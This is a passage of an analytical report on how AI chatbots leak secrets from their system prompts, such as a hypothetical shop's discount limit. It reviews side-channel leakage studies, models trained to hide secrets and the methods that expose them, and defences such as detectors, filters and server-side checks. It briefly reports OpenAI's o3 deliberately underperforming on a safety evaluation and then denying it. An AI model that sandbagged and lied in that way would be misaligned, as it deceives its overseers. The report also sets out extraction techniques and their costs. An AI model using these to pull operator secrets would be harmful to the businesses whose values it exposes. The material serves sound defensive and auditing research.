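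The same test suggests that the attack would be much harder in a realistic prompt. When the secret was one line in a personal memory file, surrounded by a biography and other numbers, recovery of two-digit secrets fell from 38% to 3% on Opus and from 49% to 1% on GPT-5.4, but stayed at about 60% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other numbers in the file may explain part of the drop. Even in the simplest prompt, recovery of four-digit secrets was only 1.4% on Opus and 2.3% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates are more than 100 times chance but far below the 82%, which came from the most successful combination of task and decoder.

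### Stronger instructions and later training

If a model leaks a number by avoiding it, a stricter instruction to avoid it could make the leak worse. Fairoze and colleagues trained decoders on replies written under one standard confidentiality instruction, then tested them on replies written under four others. The table shows the share of digits the decoders got right for two-digit secrets, where guessing would give 0.10.

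| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long formal policy | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Strict rule, with the secret after it | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Standard instruction | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Brief request to keep it private | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Note in a memory file | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.66 |

On Opus, accuracy rose from 0.054 with the brief request to 0.643 with the long policy. The wording made little difference on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suppressed its secret almost completely in every case.

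The decoders were trained only on replies written under the standard instruction, which may have lowered their scores on replies written under the others. But that can't explain why they scored higher with the long policy than with the standard instruction. The larger weakness is that each figure is based on only ten secrets, so small differences in the table mean little.

For Larkfield, a stricter confidentiality instruction could therefore involve a trade-off. Long instructions are usually meant to stop the bot from stating the value, and they may do that but make the value easier to infer from lists of numbers. The experiment measured only inference, so it doesn't show which effect would matter more for the shop.

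Training had a similar effect. The researchers used two-digit secrets to compare four versions of the open model OLMo-3-32B-Think from different stages of its training. If nothing leaked, a decoder would have 6.64 bits of uncertainty about the secret. It had 2.91 bits after the bulk training and 1.37 after the final stage. Supervised fine-tuning removed 0.98 bits and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers removed 0.52, while training on preferred replies made almost no difference.

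The first version therefore leaked more than half of the 6.64 bits before it learned to follow instructions. Some of that leak may have come from the model copying the number rather than suppressing it. Later training may also make leaks easier to detect by making replies less varied. Jang and colleagues found that OLMo-2, an earlier model in the same series, got worse at making random choices with every stage after the bulk training.

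### Ordinary text and personal memories

Few users ask a chatbot for 100 random numbers, so Fairoze and colleagues also tested more ordinary requests. Recipes, quizzes and other open-ended tasks showed no detectable leak of two-digit secrets on any model, so they tried single-digit secrets, which are easier to identify, with 178 requests that real users had sent to a chatbot. Even after they deleted every digit from the replies, the best decoder for each model identified the secret in 26% to 79% of 80 test cases, compared with 10% expected from guessing. On GPT-5.4, the most useful clues were the length of the reply and similar measurements.

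Deleting the digits leaves words such as "seven" in place, so some of the signal may still have come from numbers. There were also only ten possible secrets, and the decoders had seen all of them in training. Even so, the result suggests that a hidden value can slightly affect text that has nothing to do with it.

The researchers also tested personal memories, the notes an assistant keeps about a user between conversations. They used an invented user from CIMemories, a set of test profiles that *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes as pairing sensitive details with everyday tasks such as applying for a bank loan. The user had 15 possible memories, including facts about health and money, and each context contained a random selection of them. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out the tasks, and a trained classifier predicted from the result whether a given memory had been in the context.

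The classifier flagged 63.8% of the memories that were present and 31.9% of those that were absent. If half of the memories were present, about two-thirds of the ones it flagged would be correct. The researchers compared it with a judge, a general-purpose model that looked for memories stated in the text. When the classifier was adjusted to match the judge's false positive rate of 2.4%, it detected 14.0% of the memories present, while the judge detected 8.2%.

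The effect is small, and the classifier was trained on this one user's memories. Some of the extra 5.8 points may also have come from hints that a careful human reader would have noticed. In one example, the classifier correctly predicted that the user had read two books on adoption, although the email Opus wrote did not mention them. This example is weak evidence, because the classifier also marks almost a third of the absent memories as present.

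In a separate experiment, the researchers used crafted requests to recover Social Security numbers from a simulated personal assistant. Because this tested an active attacker, it doesn't show what ordinary answers leak.

### Secret words in stories

Holtzman and West looked for leaks in subject matter instead of digits. In their main test, they told seven models to write short stories without mentioning a secret word or hinting at it, a milder instruction than the one described earlier. The 15 secret words included "violin", "patience" and "invoice". The secret word never appeared in a story, but ideas associated with it often did. When the word was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

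The researchers measured this with two tests. The first was the test described earlier, a forced choice between two stories, in which random guessing is right 50% of the time. In the second, free guessing, the guesser read one story and had up to 20 attempts to name the word. The guesser was normally the same model that had written the stories.

| Model | Forced choice, told not to reveal | Forced choice, told to avoid all associations | Words named in free guessing, out of 30 |
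|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 |

Most of the forced-choice figures come from 420 comparisons among just 15 stories. The stories make 105 pairs, and the researchers used each pair four times by swapping the order and the word in question. One unusual story can therefore affect dozens of comparisons, so the results are less certain than their statistical tests imply.

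The evidence for a leak in the first four models is still convincing. The leak persisted, though usually more weakly, in repeat tests with random common nouns and with words the models had chosen themselves. The correct free guesses are also hard to explain by chance, since the guesser had to find the exact word among thousands.

The evidence on the last two models is weaker, although Holtzman and West conclude that all seven leak. GPT-5.4 scored below 50% with all three sets of words, so its stories may really have moved away from the secret. But DeepSeek, judging the same stories, was right exactly half the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only evidence without the stricter instruction is one score slightly below chance, from a single set of words.

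### Hiding harder

When models were told to avoid every association with the word, the guesser scored far below chance on six of the seven. One model hiding "patience" wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives at more than 90 miles an hour. Reversing the guesser's choices, as in the earlier GPT-5.4 example, would make about three-quarters of them correct for Opus.

The stricter instruction did protect the word from free guessing. Across the seven models, free guessing found 45 of 210 words under the milder instruction but only 2 under the stricter one. Knowing that a story avoids patience helps a guesser choose between two candidates, but it doesn't help much in finding the word among thousands.

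Claude Sonnet 4.6's stories could hint at its secret by what they left out, as with the missing number. When told to hide its secret, the model set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those with the secrets "violin" and "copper". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. Someone who knew this habit would suspect "lighthouse" whenever a story was set elsewhere, but they would often be wrong, because three or four stories with other secrets were also set elsewhere.

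Holtzman and West tried to hide the secret word by telling models to focus on a decoy word and not to mention that word either. On Llama 4, forced-choice accuracy for the real secret fell to 51%, while the decoy could be identified 71% of the time. The decoy reduced the leak about the real secret by 16 to 19 points on DeepSeek and Opus but did not help on Sonnet.

When guessing freely from the decoy stories, the guesser named the real secret in 12 of 75 trials and the decoy in 9, but never both in the same trial. The researchers take this as a sign that a model writes towards one concept at a time. But with numbers this small, there would be no overlap about a quarter of the time even if naming the secret and naming the decoy were unrelated.

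Short jokes leaked nothing the guesser could use, but on some models, jokes with a long set-up leaked about as much as stories did. Essays with a fixed five-paragraph structure leaked clearly only on Llama 4. The secret seems more likely to influence the subject when the model has more freedom to choose it.

Larger models also appeared to leak more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no leak, while one with 70 billion reached 84%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the figure rose from 59% at 4 billion parameters to 83% or 84% at 12 and 27 billion. But if each model judged its own stories, as in the main experiment, a small model may have left clues that it was too weak to detect. Having one strong model judge all the stories would show whether small models leak less or are only worse at detecting leaks.

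### Comparing the two experiments

The digit experiment recovered much more information. A fully recovered two-digit number gives 6.6 bits, while a forced choice that is right 79% of the time gives about a quarter of a bit. But Fairoze and colleagues needed thousands of training replies to build a decoder for each model, whereas Holtzman and West used an ordinary language model as the guesser, with no extra training and often only one story.

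Confidentiality instructions also had different effects across experiments. Without an instruction to hide the word, forced-choice scores for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet were nearly perfect. Asking the models not to reveal it lowered those scores by 20 to 27 points but made no difference for Opus. In the digit experiment, stronger instructions generally increased the leak. One possible reason is that a word in the prompt already draws a story towards it, so an instruction to hide the word has to offset this effect and may overcorrect. A two-digit number may have little influence on a random list by itself, so most of its effect comes from the instruction to avoid it.

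The same model can also do well in one test and badly in another. GPT-5.4 leaked most of the digits in its two-digit secrets, but other models couldn't identify the secret words in its stories. Gemini 3.1 Pro never stated the code in the NEVAN audit, but in the digit experiment it leaked digits under every wording of the instruction. GPT-5.4 nano and Opus both stated the code to Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, but in the digit experiment Opus leaked heavily and nano was the most resistant model. A company that tests its bot only with direct requests would learn little about what the bot's ordinary answers give away.

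### What an attacker would need

To use the digit attack on Larkfield's bot, an attacker would need to know both the model and the length of the secret, because a decoder trained on two-digit numbers cannot find a three-digit one. The bot would also have to write long lists of random numbers, and a bot restricted to questions about boots might refuse.

The preparation is cheap for short secrets. At August 2026 prices, Fairoze and colleagues put the cost of collecting replies for two-digit secrets at $7 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, $134 for Opus and $523 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The adaptive four-digit attack on Opus cost about $5,000, and an eight-digit version would cost about $18,000. The attacker sends these requests to the public model, so Larkfield would not see them. The adaptive attack then needs only one request per digit to the shop's bot, and the attacker can reuse the decoder against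 other bots running on the same model.

Larkfield's discount limit is close to what the experiment tested, since it is a two-digit number with few possible values. It may be easier to infer than a random number, because an attacker could expect a shop to choose something like 15 or 20. But the bot also uses the limit in its work, so haggling would reveal it in seven answers at no cost.

The staff access code, K7QX, is less like the secrets in these experiments. Four characters that mix letters and digits have about 1.7 million possible values, compared with 10,000 for four digits. An attacker could not list the possible values of free text, such as a sentence about a customer's health. Fairoze and colleagues did not try to extract either kind of secret, and the secret words in the story experiment were single common terms chosen for testing.

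## Models trained to hide what they know

Auditors can plant a known code in a system prompt, but studying knowledge stored in a model's weights takes more work. Researchers train a model to hold a secret they choose, so they can check every guess against it.

Researchers who train models to hide what they know mainly aim to find ways of checking models that conceal something from their developers. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it. Before anyone relies on a method to expose such concealment, the method should be able to find secrets that the testers already know.

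### The Taboo model

Some of the same researchers had earlier used a guessing game in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). They trained 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each to give hints about one common noun without ever saying it. Another model wrote the training conversations, in which an assistant gives hints and a user asks for more or guesses wrongly. The conversations never included the secret word, so each copy had to learn it from the hints. None of the copies revealed its word when the researchers simply asked for it.

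The researchers then looked for the word inside the models, using a method called the logit lens. A language model processes each token in a series of layers. Each layer adjusts a long list of numbers, called activations, and a last step converts the final layer's activations into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens applies that last step to the activations of a middle layer, which roughly shows what the model would write next if it skipped its remaining layers. In the copy whose word was "smile", the word's probability peaked around layers 30 to 37 while the model was writing a hint that did not contain it. The researchers averaged these probabilities over each reply and listed the words with the highest averages, leaving out any that the model had written.

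They also used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of features. Only a few of its roughly 16,000 features are active at once, so each tends to respond to one recognisable idea. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. In an example from the later study, picked for clarity, a model was hiding the word "gold". When it declined to say the word, its active features included those for precious metals and yellow.

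The researchers tried each method ten times on each copy and counted a success if at least one try found the word. With one candidate word per try, the logit lens and the autoencoder each succeeded on 35% of the copies. With five candidates per try, the logit lens succeeded on 75% and the autoencoder on 55%. Manipulative requests written by another model succeeded on 17.5%.

The most successful method had a second language model read the hints, without using the activations. It named the word for 95% of the copies, with one guess per try. Cywiński and colleagues give this result little weight, because a model hiding an objective would not give hints about it. But any secret a model uses in its work can leak in much the same way, as the discount limit does with Larkfield's bot.

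### Three secrets and an auditor

The later study kept the guessing game, with the words "gold", "moon" and "cloud", and added two other kinds of secret. One model received an instruction written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, and learned to follow it without revealing it. The instruction might be, for example, to reply in the style of a telegram. Other models each learned to behave as if the user was a woman or a man. In the training examples about iron intake, the "female" version recommends 18 mg a day and the "male" version 8 mg, but neither will reveal the user's gender.

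The researchers trained the models both to use a secret and to withhold it. Each gender model learned from 500 questions whose answers depend on gender, and from 150 exchanges in which someone asks for the gender and the assistant declines to give it. Afterwards, the models used their secrets about as well as copies without this training that had the secret written in the prompt.

A smaller language model acted as the auditor. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for and showed it one question and reply, usually with the output of one extraction method. The question was either ordinary, such as a request for a hint or for health advice, or a direct attempt to get the secret. The auditor had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. GPT-4 scored the best of the five by how close its meaning was to the original instruction, so the instruction results are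 similarity scores rather than success rates.

| Question | Auditor's extra help | Word | Instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 42% | 24% | 52% |
| Ordinary | Logit lens, better of two versions | 85% | 49% | 68% |
| Ordinary | Sparse autoencoder, better of two versions | 85% | 35% | 85% |
| Direct | None | 1% | 13% | 50% |
| Direct | Logit lens, better of two versions | 4% | 52% | 66% |
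| Direct | Sparse autoencoder, better of two versions | 3% | 42% | 87% |
| Direct | Model continues a reply that the tester began | 4% | 96% | 95% |
| Direct | Model writes the user's next message | 7% | 97% | 98% |

The replies alone barely helped the auditor guess the gender, which random guessing would get right 50% of the time. This is partly because the researchers wrote ordinary questions to which gender rarely mattered, such as how to improve one's posture at a desk. A single reply to a question about iron intake would have revealed the gender.

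With ordinary questions, the internal methods roughly doubled the auditor's success on the word and the instruction. When the researchers repeated the test with activations from the untrained model, the activations did not help with the word or the gender and sometimes misled the auditor, so the useful signal for those two came from the trained secret.

With direct questions, the order reversed for two of the secrets, the instruction and the gender. Both methods in which the model continues someone else's text scored 95% or more on these. The models had learned to refuse when speaking as the assistant, and these methods either start after the point where a refusal would begin or put the model in the user's role. Cywiński and colleagues class them as black-box because they need no activations, but they require control over the text around the messages, which chatbot users usually don't have.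 They also depend heavily on wording. In a preliminary test on the gender models, success rates ranged from 45% to 88% across ten ways of beginning the reply.

According to the study's abstract, continuation methods worked best for two of the three secrets and internal methods for the third, which must be the word. The detailed results support the claim about the word only for ordinary questions, where the researchers did not try continuation methods. On direct questions, no method got above 7%. The training apparently suppressed one specific English word, since the models produced it much more readily when the researchers began the reply and also asked for the word in another language.

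The 97% for the instruction is also less impressive than it looks, because a human tester could have decoded the Base64 in seconds with a free program, without the model's help. The researchers deliberately chose an auditor that could not decode Base64, so the figure measures how readily the model reveals the instruction.

### Decoders that answer questions about activations

The logit lens found the word 84% of the time when the model gave a hint, but only 4% of the time when it refused. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without using its secret, so the activations contain the secret in only a fraction of refusals. Later work suggests that this fraction is larger than their methods could detect.

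Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders that answer questions about another model's activations in plain language. A tester runs the suspect model on a prompt and records its activations from a middle layer. The decoder, a further-trained copy of the same base model, then receives a question such as what the secret word is, preceded by one placeholder token for each recorded activation. Inside the decoder, software adds the recorded activation v to the placeholder's own activation h, scaled to the same size:

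h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The decoder learned from about a million examples, made up of questions about a system prompt, yes/no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after a passage. None of the examples involved a model trained to keep a secret. Training the decoder for an 8-billion-parameter model took only ten hours on a high-end graphics processor.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the decoders on the three kinds of secret, using direct questions. The decoders found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method, and scored 59% on the instruction, compared with 52%. The comparison on the word may not be exact, because Karvonen and colleagues describe 20 models and the earlier figure comes from three. Even so, a decoder that names the right word a fifth of the time must be getting information about it from the activations, even though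 the model's replies did not reveal it.

The decoders also confabulate, almost always giving an answer even when the activations contain little relevant information. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports a test in which about half of one set of decoders' free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check. Asking repeatedly helps here too. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report a decoder that named the Taboo word correctly 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right. But only 19.4% of cases passed this filter, which discarded about 60% of the correct answers.

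A decoder's failure to find a secret is also weak evidence that the model has none. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines blind spots, where a decoder fails to put a concept into words even though the activations may contain it.

### Concealment that the testers did not build

Secrets planted by researchers may be unusually easy to find. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) warn that an artificial secret can be so narrow that it stands out inside the model for reasons unrelated to the method being tested. They therefore studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics. When asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, for example, two Qwen3 models often refused or stated falsehoods, but they occasionally answered correctly, so they must have had at least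 some of the knowledge.

The researchers asked each model each of 90 questions ten times and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts that other models had supplied and checked. Removing the role markers and letting the model continue plain text was among the most effective ways to get true answers. This fits the evidence from the gender models that refusals are tied to the assistant's role. Showing the model examples of truthful answers also worked, as did further training on honesty in unrelated subjects. No method removed all the false answers. The censored models could often recognise their own answers as false after giving them, and did so almost as well as an uncensored model when the researchers asked them to judge their replies.

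How a model is trained also affects how well it hides what it knows. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, and trained them not to confess. Models that learned their behaviour from written documents about it were easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations, and better training against confession made audits harder still. The most effective auditing tools used other models to write varied questions. Varied requests also work better than repeated ones for extracting system prompts.

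*Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) reports a case where writing the start of the model's reply recovered none of the details of a hidden objective. The same general approach scored above 95% on two of the three earlier secrets. Questioning recovered 28% to 100% of the details only after the models were trained further to admit mistakes. A developer can retrain its own models this way, but an attacker cannot retrain Larkfield's bot.

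### From trained secrets to a system prompt

The gender models show most clearly that a model can deny having information and still use it. They refused to state the user's gender but tailored their advice to it. Larkfield's bot could also deny having a discount limit and still apply it when a customer haggles.

The encoded instruction is more like a hidden variable than the word or the gender is, because it was in the prompt and not in the weights. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) used an actual system prompt to tell a model to pretend to be one of 25 famous scientists. They gave a decoder only the activations from the user's messages, which did not mention the scientist. With the decoder's answers, GPT-4 picked the right scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than when it read the whole conversation. The system prompt therefore left a detectable trace in how the model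 processed other text. However, nobody had asked the model to keep the scientist secret, and a role that shapes every reply probably leaves a stronger trace than one number does.

The success rates don't apply to Larkfield's bot. A Taboo model learned from 150 examples to withhold one particular word, whereas the bot has only one sentence in its prompt about its limit and whatever general training its developer provided. That could make the limit easier to extract by direct questioning. But training a model on one secret may leave unusually clear traces for internal methods to find, and a sentence in a prompt would not.

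Larkfield's staff access code, K7QX, is a harder case for internal methods because the bot never needs it to answer customers. Researchers expected to find the trained secrets in the activations because the models had to use those secrets. The digit experiments suggest that an unused number can still affect a model's replies when the model is told to protect it, but none of these studies looked for such a number in the activations.

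Larkfield's customers can't use internal methods, and according to Cywiński and colleagues, outside auditors generally don't get access to a model's activations either. Larkfield could use these methods itself if it runs an open model on its own computers, but if it rents a commercial model, only the provider could.

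## Tests of defences

Larkfield can reword the confidentiality instruction, check incoming and outgoing messages, and limit what the bot reads. Because it rents the model, it cannot retrain it or read its activations, but the provider can train the model to guard secrets better. Most tests of these measures cover attempts to make a model state a value, and few cover attempts to infer the value from its answers.

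### Rewriting the instruction

Rewording is a defence that takes almost no effort. Sahu and colleagues tested it against requests that ask a model to put its instructions into another format or code. They wrote 80 system prompts for invented assistants, each containing something sensitive such as a key or an internal policy, and kept the 46 whose secrets no model disclosed when asked directly. They then asked seven models for formats ranging from simple letter substitutions to configuration files. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether each reply gave away any part of the prompt, even in paraphrase. Requests for configuration-file formats were among the most successful at extracting the prompts, and requests for codes such as Morse were among the least.

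To harden the prompts, the researchers had GPT-OSS-120B rewrite them in advance. One original prompt called a key strictly confidential and said not to reveal, repeat or mention it. The new version had numbered rules that forbade revealing any part of the key or anything that would help a user rebuild it, told the model to refuse requests that would lead it to mention or confirm the key, and ranked confidentiality above every other instruction. None of the rules named a format. The table shows how often attacks using one common configuration-file format extracted something.

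| Model | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.7% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.1% | 54.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.8% | 34.8% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Mistral Small | 65.5% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.9% | 4.3% |
| Granite 4.0 H-Small | 50.0% | 29.4% |

With this format, rewriting helped every model, but six of the seven still leaked from about a quarter of the prompts or more. On Llama 3 8B, however, three of the four letter-substitution codes worked slightly more often after the rewrite, though differences that small may be due to chance.

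The same model rewrote the prompts and judged the results, which could have favoured the rewritten versions. The percentages for Mistral Small, Phi and Granite are consistent with only about 30 prompts each, not 46. The researchers deliberately left out reasoning models, so the figures probably overstate how easily a current flagship model would leak a hidden value.

A better-worded rule doesn't prevent inference and may even make it easier, as the long formal policy did on Claude Opus 4.6 in the digit experiment. A rule to refuse any request that would confirm the key also encourages selective refusal. Decoy secrets, another wording change, helped on only some models.

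### Training the model to rank instructions

OpenAI has continued the instruction-hierarchy training that Wallace and colleagues began in 2024. Its *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists attempts to reveal private information among the problems that arise when a model ranks its instructions wrongly. The newer training uses reinforcement learning on tasks with conflicting instructions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*, it has four priority levels, up from three in the earlier version, and short programs rather than a language model score the replies.

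*IH-Challenge* (2026) reports that the training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%, which cut the average failure rate by almost two-thirds. The average covers many kinds of conflict, so it doesn't measure how often the model leaks a hidden value. If a model failed 5.9% of extraction attempts, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

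The training data also had to prevent a shortcut. *IH-Challenge* points out that a model can "solve" the task of protecting its system prompt by refusing too much. A model that learned only this task might refuse to discuss anything about its role, even when a Larkfield customer asks what it can help with.

Scoring replies with a program can also reward a reply that hints at a password, unless the program checks for hints. The training does not address haggling, because it covers only conflicting instructions.

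### Detectors for suspicious questions

An operator can use a detector, a separate program that scores each message before the model receives it. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes one called AdvGuard, which scores both single messages and whole conversations.

AdvGuard uses a small language model trained on known extraction requests to give each message a risk score from 0 to 1, and blocks any message that scores above 0.8. It also checks the whole conversation by turning each message into a vector and linking it to the most similar earlier message, if the two are similar enough. Someone who keeps rewording a request builds up a cluster of linked messages, while unrelated questions mostly stay unlinked. Once a cluster has 30 messages and its total similarity is unusually high, a classifier examines the pattern of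 links. If the classifier labels the pattern an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

The researchers mixed messages from four published attacks into harmless traffic, with nine harmless messages for every attack message. AdvGuard flagged 91% to 100% of the attack messages and at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. Two existing detectors, PromptGuard 2 and LLM Guard, judge messages one at a time. They flagged only about 35% and 72%, respectively, of the messages from LeakAgent, an attack in which a specially trained model writes the requests.

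AdvGuard's own single-message detector caught at least 95% of the attack messages in one set of tests, but only 69% when the researchers hid attacks among real conversations. On one collection of conversations, it also flagged 18.3% of the harmless messages. With the conversation analysis switched on, AdvGuard caught every attack message in that collection and flagged 3.2% of the harmless ones.

Analysing whole conversations works against long attacks, but many successful attacks are short. Most captures in the NEVAN audit took one message, and one message cannot form a cluster. A haggling customer needs at most seven messages, and the adaptive digit attack needs one request per digit. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that very short sessions may escape early detection, and they exclude attackers who work together across several accounts. They argue that splitting or paraphrasing an attack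 would at least require more messages.

### What false alarms cost

A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still raise mostly false alarms, because few customers attack a shop's bot. Suppose Larkfield receives 10,000 messages a day and ten of them are extraction attempts. A detector that catches all ten and flags 3.4% of the rest raises 350 alarms, of which 340 are false. In the researchers' tests, where one message in ten was an attack, about three in four of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

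Each of the 340 may also lose more than one reply, because an alarm about the conversation ends the session, whereas an alarm about a single message blocks only one answer. The people most likely to trigger the conversation alarm are those who rephrase a question, for example because the bot misunderstood them. Larkfield could have staff review flagged conversations instead, but they would have to read hundreds a day to find a handful of attacks.

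### Output filters

An output filter checks each reply before the user receives it. The simplest kind searches for the protected string and blocks or edits any reply that contains it. Such a filter would have stopped all 300 NEVAN captures, since the audit counted only exact copies of the code. The questioner would then have asked for altered copies.

A filter that blocks every reply containing "18" would miss some leaks of Larkfield's 18 percent discount limit and block some harmless replies. If a customer gets the bot to state the limit in French, the reply contains "dix-huit" and passes. A customer who haggles can learn the limit when the bot answers yes to 18 percent and no to 19, without writing any number. The filter would also block a reply promising delivery by 18 May. A longer list of blocked strings would catch "dix-huit", but no list can catch the haggling, because the yes and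 the no contain nothing to match.

False alarms are rarer for a distinctive value such as K7QX, but the filter can confirm a guess. If a customer asks the bot to copy out four codes, and the bot copies all of them but the filter removes only K7QX, the customer can infer that K7QX is the hidden value.

Nayan and colleagues compared a filter with other defences. They ran two automated attacks, which adjust their requests based on earlier results, against four small open models. The table gives the range across the attacks and models. Similarity measures how close the attacker's reconstruction came to the prompt's meaning, where 1 is a perfect match.

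| Defence | Whole prompt extracted | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% to 98% | 0.81 to 0.99 |
| Reminders before and after the user's message | 37% to 95% | 0.64 to 0.99 |
| Output filter | 9% to 33% | 0.33 to 0.63 |
| Prompt replaced by a disguised equivalent | 1% to 14% | 0.09 to 0.30 |
| PromptKeeper, which replaces replies that seem to leak | 0% to 3% | 0.01 to 0.22 |
| AdvGuard | 1% to 9% | 0.02 to 0.25 |

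The filter stopped most complete copies of the prompt but let through much of its meaning. PromptKeeper did about as well as AdvGuard using a different method. It uses a statistical test to check whether a reply leaks the prompt, and if so, has the model answer again with a dummy prompt in place of the real one. None of these figures measures how often a single value leaked, because a reply that gave only the line with Larkfield's limit would not count as a whole prompt and might score low on similarity.

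An attacker can also get a model to encode a secret in a prearranged feature of its text. Fairoze and colleagues tested this on a simulated assistant with a nine-digit Social Security number. Their crafted requests recovered the full number in about 74% of trials on Claude Opus 4.6 and 41% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Direct requests never recovered it. The researchers add that a language model that checks text for leaks has the same weakness as a filter, because it looks only for secrets that the text states, paraphrases or implies.

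### Monitoring the model as it writes

A filter that waits for the complete reply may act too late when several models work together, because one model's reply becomes part of the next one's context. *PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) therefore checks each token as the model produces it.

PRISM relies on a drop in the model's uncertainty about the next token. At most points in a sentence, many words could come next, but when a model copies a random key from its context, each further token becomes almost certain. PRISM combines this drop with 15 other signals, such as whether the text looks like a password or an access key, into a risk score from 0 to 1. It lets the text pass below 0.3, masks the token from 0.3 up to 0.6, and stops the reply at 0.6 or above.

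A test of the defence PRISM used four small models that passed work along a chain and could read files containing secrets. Without a defence, 71.2% of 2,000 tasks leaked at least one secret in the final output. A written instruction to protect secrets lowered this to 49.3%, the scanner detect-secrets to 43.3%, a trained program that labels sensitive passages to 15.0%, and PRISM to 0%.

PRISM's reported result of zero leaks needs independent confirmation because the other reported figures are inconsistent. PRISM reportedly left 89.3% of outputs unchanged, but if 71.2% of the outputs contained secrets, removing them should have changed at least that many. The researchers also report no false alarms on the full benchmark, but about one alarm in seven was false on a 200-task subset.

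Tapwal and colleagues also disguised the secrets in eight ways, such as adding spaces or re-encoding the characters. PRISM still detected at least 95.9% of them. Adding a space after every four characters cut detect-secrets' detection rate from 98.6% to 4.1%, which shows how fragile pattern matching can be. But the comparison may overstate how well PRISM handles disguised secrets. If the researchers disguised text that a model had already written normally, the recorded probabilities would still be those for the undisguised text. A model that writes the disguised form itself might produce different probabilities.

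In a smaller test, PRISM leaked in 1.4% of cases when it used only the signals available from text. Without the strongest text signals, it missed 4 of 26 leaking tasks. PRISM therefore seems to rely heavily on recognising what a key looks like, so it may protect Larkfield's limit less well, because 18 looks like any other number. A yes or no to a haggling customer also contains no copied secret to detect. The researchers did not test attackers who deliberately disturb the signals.

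### Limits on the number of questions

An operator can also cap the number of messages per session, account or day. This helps when an attack needs many messages, but not when a single request is enough. If a bot has a 1 in 100 chance of revealing its code on each independent attempt, a cap of ten reduces an attacker's chance of getting it from 95% over 300 attempts to about 10%. The cap would also hinder an attacker trying to piece together a code from selective refusals, which might take nearly 2,000 messages.

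A message cap also offers little protection against trained decoders, because they need only a few replies from the shop's own bot. Any cap also depends on recognising who is asking. If a new account takes a minute to open, a cap of ten messages per account adds only a minute's delay for every ten messages.

### Keeping the value outside the model

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* recommends keeping sensitive data out of system prompts. In one of its examples, which is close to Larkfield's case, attackers learn the limits on a customer's transactions and loans from the prompt and use that knowledge to get round them. OWASP traces the underlying fault to the application's design, in which the operator has stored sensitive data in the wrong place or relied on the model, rather than ordinary software, to check what each user may do. OWASP also warns that attackers can work out many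 of a prompt's restrictions by using the application and watching the results, without seeing the exact wording.

Larkfield could follow this advice by moving its discount limit to a server, where ordinary code would apply it:

1. A customer asks the bot for 25 percent off.
2. The bot sends the server the order number and the figure 25.
3. The server compares 25 with the limit of 18 and returns only "declined".
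4. The bot passes the answer on to the customer.

The number 18 never enters the context window, so no request for a translation or a configuration file can extract it. The bot also has no number to avoid, so suppression disappears. The server also enforces the limit, however persuasive the customer is. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues recall that in 2023 the sales bot of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville accepted an offer of one dollar for a new Tahoe and called it legally binding. A price check on a server would have rejected the offer.

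A customer can still find the server's limit by haggling. Requests for 50, 25, 12, 18, 21 and 19 percent in turn get the same answers as before and reveal the limit in six checks. The server also has to restrict the number of attempts, which it can count reliably because it handles every one.

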